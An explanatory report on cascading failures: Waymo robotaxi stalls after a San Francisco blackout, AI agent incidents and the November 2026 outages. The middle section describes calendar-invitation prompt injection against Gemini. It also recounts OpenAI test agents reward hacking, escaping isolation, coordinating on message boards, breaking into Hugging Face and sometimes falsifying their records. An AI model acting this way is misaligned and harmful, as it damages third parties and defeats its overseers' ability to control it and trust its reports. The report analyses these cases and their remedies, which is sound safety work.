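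A real queue would not grow so regularly, since a car that is already waiting does not need to send another request, and 600 waiting cars would be most of the fleet. But waiting cars also hold up traffic, which can trap more cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the robotaxis in the pictures were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing the second car in a line to proceed does no good until the first one has moved. Smith suspected that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

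The order in which assistants answer matters as much as their speed. The car in front of the fire engine waits 15 minutes like all the others if they take requests as they come, but only a few seconds if they take urgent cases first, which barely lengthens the wait for the other cars. Firefighters had no reliable way to get a car moved up the queue, because the hotline, the backup for a car that could not move, had slowed down too. At the city hearing in March 2026, Waymo explained that the surge in requests had delayed answers from both the assistants and the hotline.

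### Why the safeguard worked in a small fleet

In its blog post, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to the company's current size. The checks had worked in smaller outages. According to Fortune (2025), Waymo was on course to provide more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as in 2024.

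A big fleet may not cope as well as a small one, even if the company hires assistants as it adds cars. The following example, again with invented numbers, shows why. On an ordinary day, each car needs help 5% of the time, independently of the other cars. In a blackout, 20% of the cars need help at once.

| | 10 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cars needing help at a given moment, ordinary day | 0.5 on average | 50 on average |
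| Assistants on duty | 3 | 70 |
| Cars needing help at once in a blackout | 2 | 200 |
| Cars left waiting | 0 | 130 |

On an ordinary day, both teams are large enough more than 99% of the time. The bigger fleet needs far fewer assistants per car because requests from many cars average out, so employing only 70 makes sense. But requests average out only when the cars need help for unrelated reasons, and in a blackout they all need it for the same reason. The small fleet copes because it has three assistants for ten cars, a high ratio that the company needs anyway for ordinary days when several cars happen to need help at once.

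Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to *SB 1246* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a bill. That is about one for every 43 cars, though the committee did not know how many of the cars were on the road at once.

A street can also handle only so many stopped cars. Drivers will go around one stalled robotaxi, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, but a few in a row look dangerous. Stopping when in doubt is usually the safest choice for a single car, but when dozens stop on the same streets, an ambulance may not get through. A test with one car at one dark signal would have gone well, because the car would have stopped, sent a query, received a prompt answer and driven on.

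### An exceptional event or a foreseeable one

In its filing, Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge" and argued that it raised no safety or reliability issues for the CPUC to address in its new rules. The outage was unusual, and the city's emergency department had advised residents to stay at home. The cars also crossed most of the dark signals without trouble. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company too. He told the San Francisco Chronicle, in an article reprinted by Mass Transit, that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without the extra check. Many of the jams probably could have, but the check exists for junctions where the software might be wrong.

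Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, described the robotaxi stalls as an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He said designers often program such cars to stop and request help when uncertain, and this time the company received more requests than it could handle. He blamed the planning around the driving software more than the software itself. He wanted regulators to require proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported.

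Smith attributed more of the problem to the design, which may treat each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. He also questioned the official description of the cars. Under the industry's scale, a level 4 car needs no human to take over, while a level 3 car does. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in a moving lane until someone helps, where a human driver would not.

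The evidence mostly favours Koopman and Smith over Waymo. A large power cut in San Francisco was foreseeable, even if its exact date wasn't. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that allowed for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. The hotline had also failed before. According to SFMTA, city dispatchers made five calls to it on 8 June 2025, lasting 38 minutes in all, without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Waymo's own statement that its checks dated from an earlier, smaller stage also suggests a planning failure.

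Koopman's and Smith's readings suggest different remedies, and either would work in the queue example. The company could employ enough assistants to clear 60 requests a minute, or it could change the software so that the cars send a third fewer requests.

### The fixes and the gridlock of 4 July 2026

Waymo mainly chose to reduce how often its cars send requests to human assistants. It told the CPUC that it could now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests at dark signals. An internal alert now warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. At the hearing, Waymo also described better training for hotline staff and a way to prioritize urgent problems. SFCTA noted that the company declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars or to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

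These changes address dark traffic signals, but other conditions can also stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Crowds and traffic caused these stoppages, so marking a blackout on the map would not have helped.

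Some cars ran out of battery while they waited. Tow trucks then took hours to reach them through the same congestion, city officials said in CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. The jam disabled cars and delayed the trucks that could have cleared it, which makes this a feedback loop as well as a cascade. In ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026), the mayor said that, according to reports, the cars' manual overrides "did not work as designed".

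Waymo caused only part of the disruption. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* also described crowds of pedestrians and long bus lines, and the city's transport agency apologised for its own failures that night. Waymo answered the criticism by citing events that had gone well, including World Cup matches.

In October 2026 the city tried a simpler remedy. It barred robotaxis from part of the waterfront during Fleet Week, a naval festival, but let in taxis with drivers. Smith told ABC7 that such bans could work for a while but not permanently, because a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency-room technician has to reach the hospital.

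Future robotaxis may be harder to remove. San Francisco's firefighters and police have often moved stalled robotaxis by getting in and using the ordinary controls, but some newer models don't have them. Amazon's Zoox, for example, builds a vehicle without a steering wheel. The city warned in *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that a fleet-wide failure of such vehicles could do much more harm, because responders would need a tow truck for each one.

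### The crash record

Waymo's cars appear to crash less often than human drivers. Axios reported on new research that found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 76% fewer in Phoenix. The Assembly Committee on Transportation said companies across the United States had reported 218 injury crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, seven of them with serious injuries, and two deaths. These totals cover all companies and do not adjust for how far the vehicles drove.

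A fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year. If a fleet drives four times as far and its crash rate drops by a quarter, it has three times as many crashes. Residents see the total, but the rate better measures how safely the cars drive.

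Neither figure includes the harm done on 20 December. A car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes is not recorded as a crash. Robotaxis may well prevent injuries on most days and still make a blackout or an earthquake worse, and a larger fleet would increase both effects.

### Rules since the blackout

California had begun tightening its rules before the fireworks. Regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reported that cars must also leave an emergency zone within two minutes of being ordered to. Both rules address problems from the December blackout, but a company can meet the first by answering the call, even if it can't then move the car.

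The DMV can now also penalize a company by limiting its number of cars, its hours or the types of road it uses. Previously it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. On 11 November 2026 it banned Waymo from the state's freeways after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, three of them into the same closure. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. The problem recurred despite that action, which is a reason to test the blackout fix before the next large outage rather than rely on the company's description of it.

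Legislators argued mostly about staffing. An early version of the state bill SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three cars. A later version changed this to one for every five, or about 166 workers for the 829 cars in the blackout. The Assembly committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can supervise five to seven vehicles well. But they studied people who watch cars continuously, while Waymo's assistants wait for requests. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often cars request help. This is a good objection for ordinary days, but in a blackout the number of cars that might request help at once depends largely on the size of the fleet.

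SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026, and the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) no longer mentions a ratio. Companies must instead have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could run at once. This requirement seems to concern connections more than staff, so a car with a working connection may still wait for someone to answer. The law also requires companies to tell a city immediately where their cars are during a fleet-wide failure, and to send local technicians when staff cannot recover cars remotely.

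In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed similar nationwide duties to coordinate with first responders, The Voice (2026) reported in July. Mayor Lurie wanted companies to run tests and exercises before deployment to prove they could handle major events.

SB 1246 does not take effect until 1 July 2028. The fleet can grow a good deal before then because the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California on 14 August 2026, six weeks after the fireworks (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). During the review, CPUC staff had asked Waymo for more information on its procedures for disruptions, but CPUC (2026) described these as procedures for rider safety, not for keeping the road clear for ambulances.

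## AI agents that act across accounts, homes and companies

An AI agent can take actions through tools, accounts or devices as well as produce text. A robotaxi's software controls one car, but an agent can act in several domains at once when people connect it to email, calendars, household devices or a company's computers. The agent itself can then carry a failure across the boundary between systems. In 2025, for example, researchers got Google's assistant to operate household devices by sending its user a calendar invitation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing in isolation reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

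### How a calendar came to control a boiler

An ordinary calendar program stores and displays the title of an appointment but never acts on the words in it, because the program's instructions are in its code and the title is only data. A language model has no such firm division between instructions and data. It receives the developer's rules, the user's question and any emails or appointments it has looked up as one stream of text, and responds to all of it. Training makes a model more likely to follow its user's instructions than those in a stranger's email, but does not guarantee this. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google had acknowledged that models sometimes have trouble telling the two apart.

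Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An AI system reads an outsider's text as data and then follows it as an instruction. The outsider can do this without breaking into the user's account. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, an attacker can share harmful content with a user, who then unknowingly includes it in a request to Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

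An AI assistant that can only summarise appointments can at worst produce a bad summary, but if it also controls the boiler, anyone who can add an appointment to the calendar may be able to turn the boiler on. If an assistant reads five kinds of content that outsiders can write, such as emails and shared files, and controls eight devices and accounts, there are 40 routes from an outsider to an action. Each additional device adds five more. A householder who connects the boiler probably doesn't consider who can send calendar invitations.

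### The household tests

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and tested them on their own Gemini accounts and devices. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the invitation's title along with the rest of the calendar. When the user then thanked it, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation.

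Google had tried to keep the domains apart. Gemini used separate agents for the calendar and the home, each with its own private working text, and only a central model could start them. This stopped the calendar agent from commanding the home agent directly. But the calendar agent had to report the appointments to the central model, and its report included the title, so the title's text still reached the model that could start the home agent.

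Other invitations deleted appointments, leaked meeting titles or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes the video attack as "lateral movement", the security term for an intruder passing from one system into another. Nassi and colleagues counted 14 attack scenarios, though they did not carry out every one themselves. For planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, for example, they relied on an earlier demonstration.

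The attacks could work only if the attacker had the victim's email address and the victim's calendar settings let the invitation in. Nassi and colleagues pointed out that accepting invitations only from known senders would stop a stranger but not a spouse, a boss or a former friend. Their videos show that the attacks could work, but don't measure how often they would fail.

### What "very likely" meant

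To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from the car industry that combines the likelihood of an attack with its impact. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Their descriptions give these scores for the household attacks, first as they found Gemini and then with a set of defences they proposed:

| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
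|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| Action needed from the user | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |
| Rating | Very likely | Unlikely |

They rated opening the windows a critical risk, because a burglar could get in or someone could photograph the resident. They rated switching on the boiler or the lights a high risk. They reported that 73% of the threats were rated high or above, but their list shows 10 of 14, which is 71%. With the defences in place, the risk fell to medium for the windows and to low for the boiler and lights.

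The "very likely" rating describes how easy the attack is, since none of the six factors measures how many people would want to open a stranger's windows. The paper mentions that attacks on AI systems had seldom occurred outside research. The improved ratings were also recalculated without testing an attack on a protected assistant. They depend on the guess that an attacker would then need months of work, costly computers and detailed knowledge of the defences. The average of 1.17 is only just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise it to 1.33 and make opening the windows a high risk again.

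### Google's defences

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences before they published. In a statement for the paper, Google thanked them but called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its product. Google said it had added programs that look for injected instructions, stricter handling of web links, and more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* lists these among five layers of defence, which also include notifying users about attacks.

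Asking the user to confirm is the most direct way to stop an attacker from turning on the boiler through the assistant, because the approval comes from a person rather than from text the attacker can write. But this works only if people read the requests, and someone who approves twenty harmless ones a day may well approve the next without looking. Nassi and colleagues therefore suggested asking for confirmation when the assistant acts after reading outside content, so that a user who just says "turn on the boiler" is not interrupted. They also wanted a button to undo whatever the assistant had done.

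Teaching the model to ignore injected instructions gives weaker protection, because attackers can adjust their wording until something works. Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find such weaknesses. SecurityWeek reported that attacks that adapted this way succeeded more often against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind. In a later account of how it protects its office software, Google wrote that prompt injection is not a problem it can solve once and then move on from.

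### OpenAI's agents under test

The agents that entered Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and nobody outside OpenAI had misdirected them. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the most a model could do, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

Most of what people outside OpenAI know comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

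Many of the 898 tasks were accidentally impossible. There were 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. OpenAI had also trained its research model, which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, to be highly persistent. An agent with an impossible task and several days to work on it kept looking for other ways to get a passing score.

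The agents were separate, but they all used the same internal service for obtaining software, and some began leaving notes for each other there. OpenAI's chronology shows how long this went on before Hugging Face was affected:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices instances of this at around the same time |
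| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity crashes the shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it and closes the known gaps |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an intruder has been in its systems |
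| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert and finds that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI did not foresee the attack, but by July it could have foreseen something like it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also said that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents were not aware of the message board or of the significance of the agents' communication. The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the gaps the agents had already used, but agents found another less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

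### How 1,200 agents became one problem

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They sent over 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work and others recruited helpers. Agents with little working time left ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test but which gave the others information.

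A trial with a few agents could easily have missed all this. Suppose one agent in a thousand finds a way to contact the others. A trial with ten agents has a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a run with 20,000 would include about 20 (METR puts the actual number of agents at tens of thousands). Once the first of them posts its discovery, the other agents don't have to find the method themselves. METR thought the group had reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even if it ran for a long time.

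The agents were also mostly copies of one model. METR often saw them act on messages that seemed far too short to understand, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same model working on a similar task. Sharing a model leads systems to make the same mistakes in hiring and forecasting, and here it seems to have helped more than a thousand agents cooperate in something their operator had not allowed. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

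### What the attack did

Some of the agents found Hugging Face users' login keys that were already exposed on the internet. The users had presumably created the keys for ordinary work such as uploading data. The agents used these keys, along with flaws in the site's own systems, to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data, then put part of that data in public areas of the site. They also gained administrator access to a group of servers.

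The known damage was limited relative to that access. OpenAI reported that an attempt to change Hugging Face's code never reached the working product and that its own customers' data were unaffected. The agents also used an account at a company OpenAI did not name, took over a program belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems.

OpenAI's safeguards did not end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its part when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login keys and learned that Hugging Face had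 already cancelled them because of the break-in.

### The dispute about motives

OpenAI called the behaviour reward hacking, meaning getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. It said the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions to copy. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about the program that marked the test, so that they could deceive it.

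The evidence comes from the reasoning that the models write out before they act. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% gave the marking program as their main reason, and about 30% gave solutions or records of earlier attempts. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because 97 agents mentioned the marking program and 89 mentioned solutions or records. METR had an AI model sort the reasons and did not check the results closely.

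The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers. They concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the marking program would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this. According to METR, the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks, but they attacked another company to get around the check they expected.

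People also disagree about whether the agents knew they were doing something forbidden. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have considered it cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later evidence contradicts Fortune's suggestion, though not Carreira's remark. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. METR found at most six that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

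METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI set the period, agreed the questions with METR and could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. METR also acknowledged that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some editing decisions. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

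### Incidents at other companies

The attack on Hugging Face is one of several reported incidents. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents set up improvised message boards. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cites OpenAI's statement that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from the attack. These cases show that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, but not how common it is, because companies decide how much to publish.

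### Misdirected agents and persistent agents

Gemini opened a window because it followed an outsider's text instead of its user's request. OpenAI's agents were still pursuing the score OpenAI had set them, but they did so through a company outside the test. A perfect defence against strangers' messages would have protected the householder, but it would not have stopped the first OpenAI agent from looking for a way out of the test.

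The message board, however, combined the two problems. Agents read notes there from sources with no authority over them, and many carried out the requests in them. METR suggested that they may have mistaken other agents' requests for instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, the group began signing messages cryptographically, which could prove which agent had sent an order but not that it had the right to give it.

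These differences affect which remedies can work. A householder is there to refuse when the assistant is about to open a window. Nobody could have approved each message when they arrived every six seconds for five days, and the actions behind them were far more numerous. Large numbers of agents need limits set before they start, and other software has to do most of the monitoring.

### Remedies and their measured effects

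OpenAI removed the shared software service from this research environment. It now runs high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a failure in one should not open a way out. Other programs monitor the agents' reasoning and actions and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI also stopped training and using the research model on 25 July.

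OpenAI published early measurements. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its commercial products, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI checked. The company calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

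OpenAI obtained these results itself, after it knew what to look for. The reduction is also more reassuring about its products than about its tests, because the tests deliberately leave out some of the usual safeguards. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a very large group. If 700 agents would otherwise have joined an attack, seven would still join, and a single agent can post a way for the others to escape.

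Monitoring depends on accurate records, and the two reports differ on how much the agents could falsify them. METR found that about 7% of the agents it studied had made parts of their records show a false action or result, although every case it saw was a small and obvious test. OpenAI stated that no such attempt it observed affected the records its monitors use. Both may be right if the monitors use a different copy from the one the agents altered, but a company that relies on monitoring has to keep that copy where agents cannot access it.

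Narrower permissions would have helped both in the home and at Hugging Face. An assistant that reads strangers' invitations could be allowed to turn the heating down but not to open a window. A login key for uploading one set of data could expire after a day, making it useless to anyone who found it months later. Each limit makes the system less convenient to use, and people usually grant the wider permission to avoid being asked again.

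## The outages of November 2026

From 12 to 17 November 2026, technology failures disrupted Microsoft, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier, and many people suspected AI. None of the causes these organisations had given by early December involved AI. The failure that grounded flights across the US began when a technician installed a router in Arkansas.

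### Six failures in four working days

The Los Angeles Times and the Russian magazine Profile.ru reported what each organisation gave as the cause:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email, Teams and Copilot services | A hidden software defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads | Company statement with some detail |
| 13 November | The US air traffic control network | A router installation that flooded the network with messages | Testimony to Congress, based on a preliminary analysis |
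| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking | A software bug in the bank's own equipment | Company statement with little detail |
| 16 November | A United Airlines system | None published | None |
| 17 November | NSANet, the NSA's classified internal network | "Temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance | Agency statement that outsiders cannot check |
| 17 November | Apple services, including iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update | Company statement that does not describe the update |

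Microsoft explained its outage more specifically than the other three companies did. It said its servers had more traffic and less capacity than usual, which exposed a defect that had been in the software since July. Business Standard reported that the outage lasted about 24 hours. Staff at British hospitals and doctors' surgeries lost access to email and to systems for sharing patient information, and three Indian airlines had trouble with their email support. As in the CrowdStrike outage, organisations in different countries and industries had problems at the same time because they used the same supplier.

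On the day of JPMorgan's outage, people also reported problems at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and the payment service Zelle. Those reports do not show that the other banks' systems failed, since a customer whose transfer to a Chase account goes missing may blame either bank. According to Profile.ru, CNN found no truth in viral stories that week about an outage at the retailer Costco and a secret test of the power grid.

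### How one router stopped departures nationwide

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control, and its contractor L3Harris maintains the network that carries radar data and radio calls. The FAA is replacing the network's copper lines with fibre optic cable. Older equipment still produces signals designed for copper, so the converted sites need a device to translate between copper and fibre signals. At El Dorado, a radio site in rural Arkansas, the device was a Juniper router made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

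The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, explained the failure to a House committee on 1 December, as reported in WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. He said a technician tried to install the router on 21 October but could not get it to work. The technician returned on 13 November and had the same problem. Nobody knew that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said.

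The backup for the fibre line was an old copper line, and the new router began flooding the network through it. According to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*, a multicasting setting, which sends the same message to many recipients at once, made the flooding worse. The setting was on by default, but the site did not need it. The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Bedford compared the flooding to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker disables a system by sending it too many requests, except that this one came from inside the network.

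The flood overwhelmed the older routers that direct radar and radio signals. Signals began dropping out and returning at 17 of the 22 regional centres that guide high-altitude flights. Controllers normally switch to a backup radio within about a minute, but these interruptions affected both the main and backup lines. An intermittent signal can also be harder to handle than a dead one, because the controller has to keep judging whether to trust it.

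The instability began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*, and about 18 minutes later the FAA ordered a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all landed safely. By 7:05 p.m. airlines had diverted 827 flights, 670 of them back to their departure airports. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the network stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

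Bedford was surprised that a faulty installation "so far out in rural America" could affect the whole country. The exact sequence would have been hard to predict, but flooding is a familiar problem in computer networks, and L3Harris had three weeks after the failed attempt in October to find the damaged fibre. Another new router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned. Its part in the failure remains unclear, and Bedford's testimony focused on the router in Arkansas.

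### Sixty-eight routers without trouble

Officials said technicians had installed the same type of device at least 68 times before without problems. L3Harris said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites and cited "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification" in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

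This record is less reassuring than it sounds. The flood seems to have required a damaged fibre line, a copper backup, a setting left on and a technician who carried on despite the difficulty. If the 68 earlier sites had sound fibre, they did not test how the router would behave on a damaged line. CrowdStrike's tests had the same gap, because they never used the one value that would have triggered the failure.

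Even if some of the 68 sites had presented a risk, 68 may have been too few to reveal it. Suppose one installation in a hundred would cause a flood. The chance of all 68 going well would be 0.99^68, or about 50%. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, so at the same rate it should expect about 36 floods.

The FAA has since turned off the function on about 60 other routers and suspended further installations. The function was unneeded, and the FAA could easily have turned it off before the first router went into service. L3Harris told lawmakers that it had installed 400 of the new routers but that only 69 were operating, less than 2% of the number planned. Old and new equipment will therefore have to work together for some time, and the failure arose at the connection between them.

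### How many flights airlines cancelled

Published totals range from 2,500 to more than 18,000, mainly because they cover different days and were compiled at different times. Reporters compiled some of them while airlines were still cancelling flights.

The tracking company FlightAware had counted 9,132 cancellations for Friday 13 November by early the next morning, including international flights. The FAA later reported 12,462 cancellations, but Travel Noire (2026) noted that not all of these resulted from the ground stop. The analytics company Cirium estimated that airlines had scheduled only about 11,000 departures from US airports after 4 p.m., so the FAA's figure must include other flights, such as arrivals from abroad or flights cancelled for unrelated reasons.

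On Saturday, FlightAware's count of cancelled flights was 3,374 at six in the morning and eventually reached more than 6,600. The Korea Times' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026) reported more than 2,500. On Sunday, airlines cancelled just over 1,300 flights, or 5.2% of the schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026). The usual rate before the failure was 3.4%, so most of Sunday's cancellations would probably have happened anyway.

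The latest figures for the three days add up to about 20,400 cancellations. Reuters reported over 18,000, and Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* reported more than 16,000. At the usual rate, airlines would have cancelled about 3,800 of the roughly 112,000 flights on those days, so the failure might explain the other 16,600 or so. This estimate is rough because the FAA, FlightAware and Cirium do not count exactly the same flights.

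The figure of 1.5 million affected passengers is Cirium's estimate of how many people had planned to travel on the 11,000 Friday departures. It presumably includes some who flew late that evening.

The four-hour halt left aircraft and crews in the wrong places, so cancellations continued through the weekend. The aviation consultant Andrew Charlton pointed out that one aircraft flies a chain of routes in a day, so a missed first flight also affects passengers at airports the aircraft was due to reach much later. Blocking the router's traffic stopped the cascade the router had started in the FAA's network, but not the one it had started in the airlines' schedules.

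### Who was to blame

L3Harris blamed an "incompatibility" between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. It said it had asked the manufacturer to modify its software. HPE replied that its device had worked as the installer configured it and that nobody had asked the company for a software change.

Both could be telling the truth about the request, because L3Harris may have asked Cisco, a different company, for the change. WPXI (2026) reported that L3Harris did not name the manufacturer. The older routers came from Cisco, which has not commented.

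The FAA blamed the device's installation and configuration. Bedford said investigators had at first suspected the device itself as well, but that two of the three turned out to be the cause. This largely clears HPE's device, but it does not contradict L3Harris's point about incompatibility, because two routers can be incompatible for years without harm until someone connects them in an unusual way. Each company has emphasised the part of the explanation that another company is responsible for.

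Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy complained at a Senate hearing on 2 December that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs. L3Harris answered that FAA officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since 14 November. Duffy asked for an independent investigation of the contractor and an audit of how the FAA supervised it. He also told the senators that his department had to watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). The FAA shares responsibility because nobody was monitoring the network well enough, as both Duffy and Bedford admitted.

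The government also had a financial reason to blame old equipment. After the failure, Duffy nearly doubled his request to Congress for modernising air traffic control, to about $50 billion. The equipment is old, and in WUWM's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bedford described floppy disks, paper slips and 3D-printed spare parts. But the flood came from a new device during an upgrade, so more money will reduce the risk only if some of it pays for careful installation and testing.

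### Direct involvement of AI

Officials and companies denied that AI agents had caused the outages. Microsoft ruled them out as the cause of its own failure. Duffy said that SMART, a new AI tool at the FAA, had played no part in the ground stop. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also denied that the outages were a cyberattack.

Marcus Rogers, who directs a computer forensics laboratory at Purdue University, questioned such quick denials, asking how an organisation that does not yet know the cause can know that there was no attack. This is a good objection to what officials said in the first few days, since Duffy himself said four days after the ground stop that its root cause was still unclear.

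Later evidence has mostly answered Rogers about the FAA outage. Bedford testified that the flood of messages resulted from a person, a damaged line and a badly configured router, and L3Harris agrees that such a flood overwhelmed the network. Nothing in this explanation requires AI. Microsoft's denial is weaker because outsiders have only the company's word, though a defect from July that appears under heavy load is an ordinary kind of software fault. Apple's and the NSA's explanations are too vague to rule out much, and United has given none, but the lack of an explanation isn't evidence of AI.

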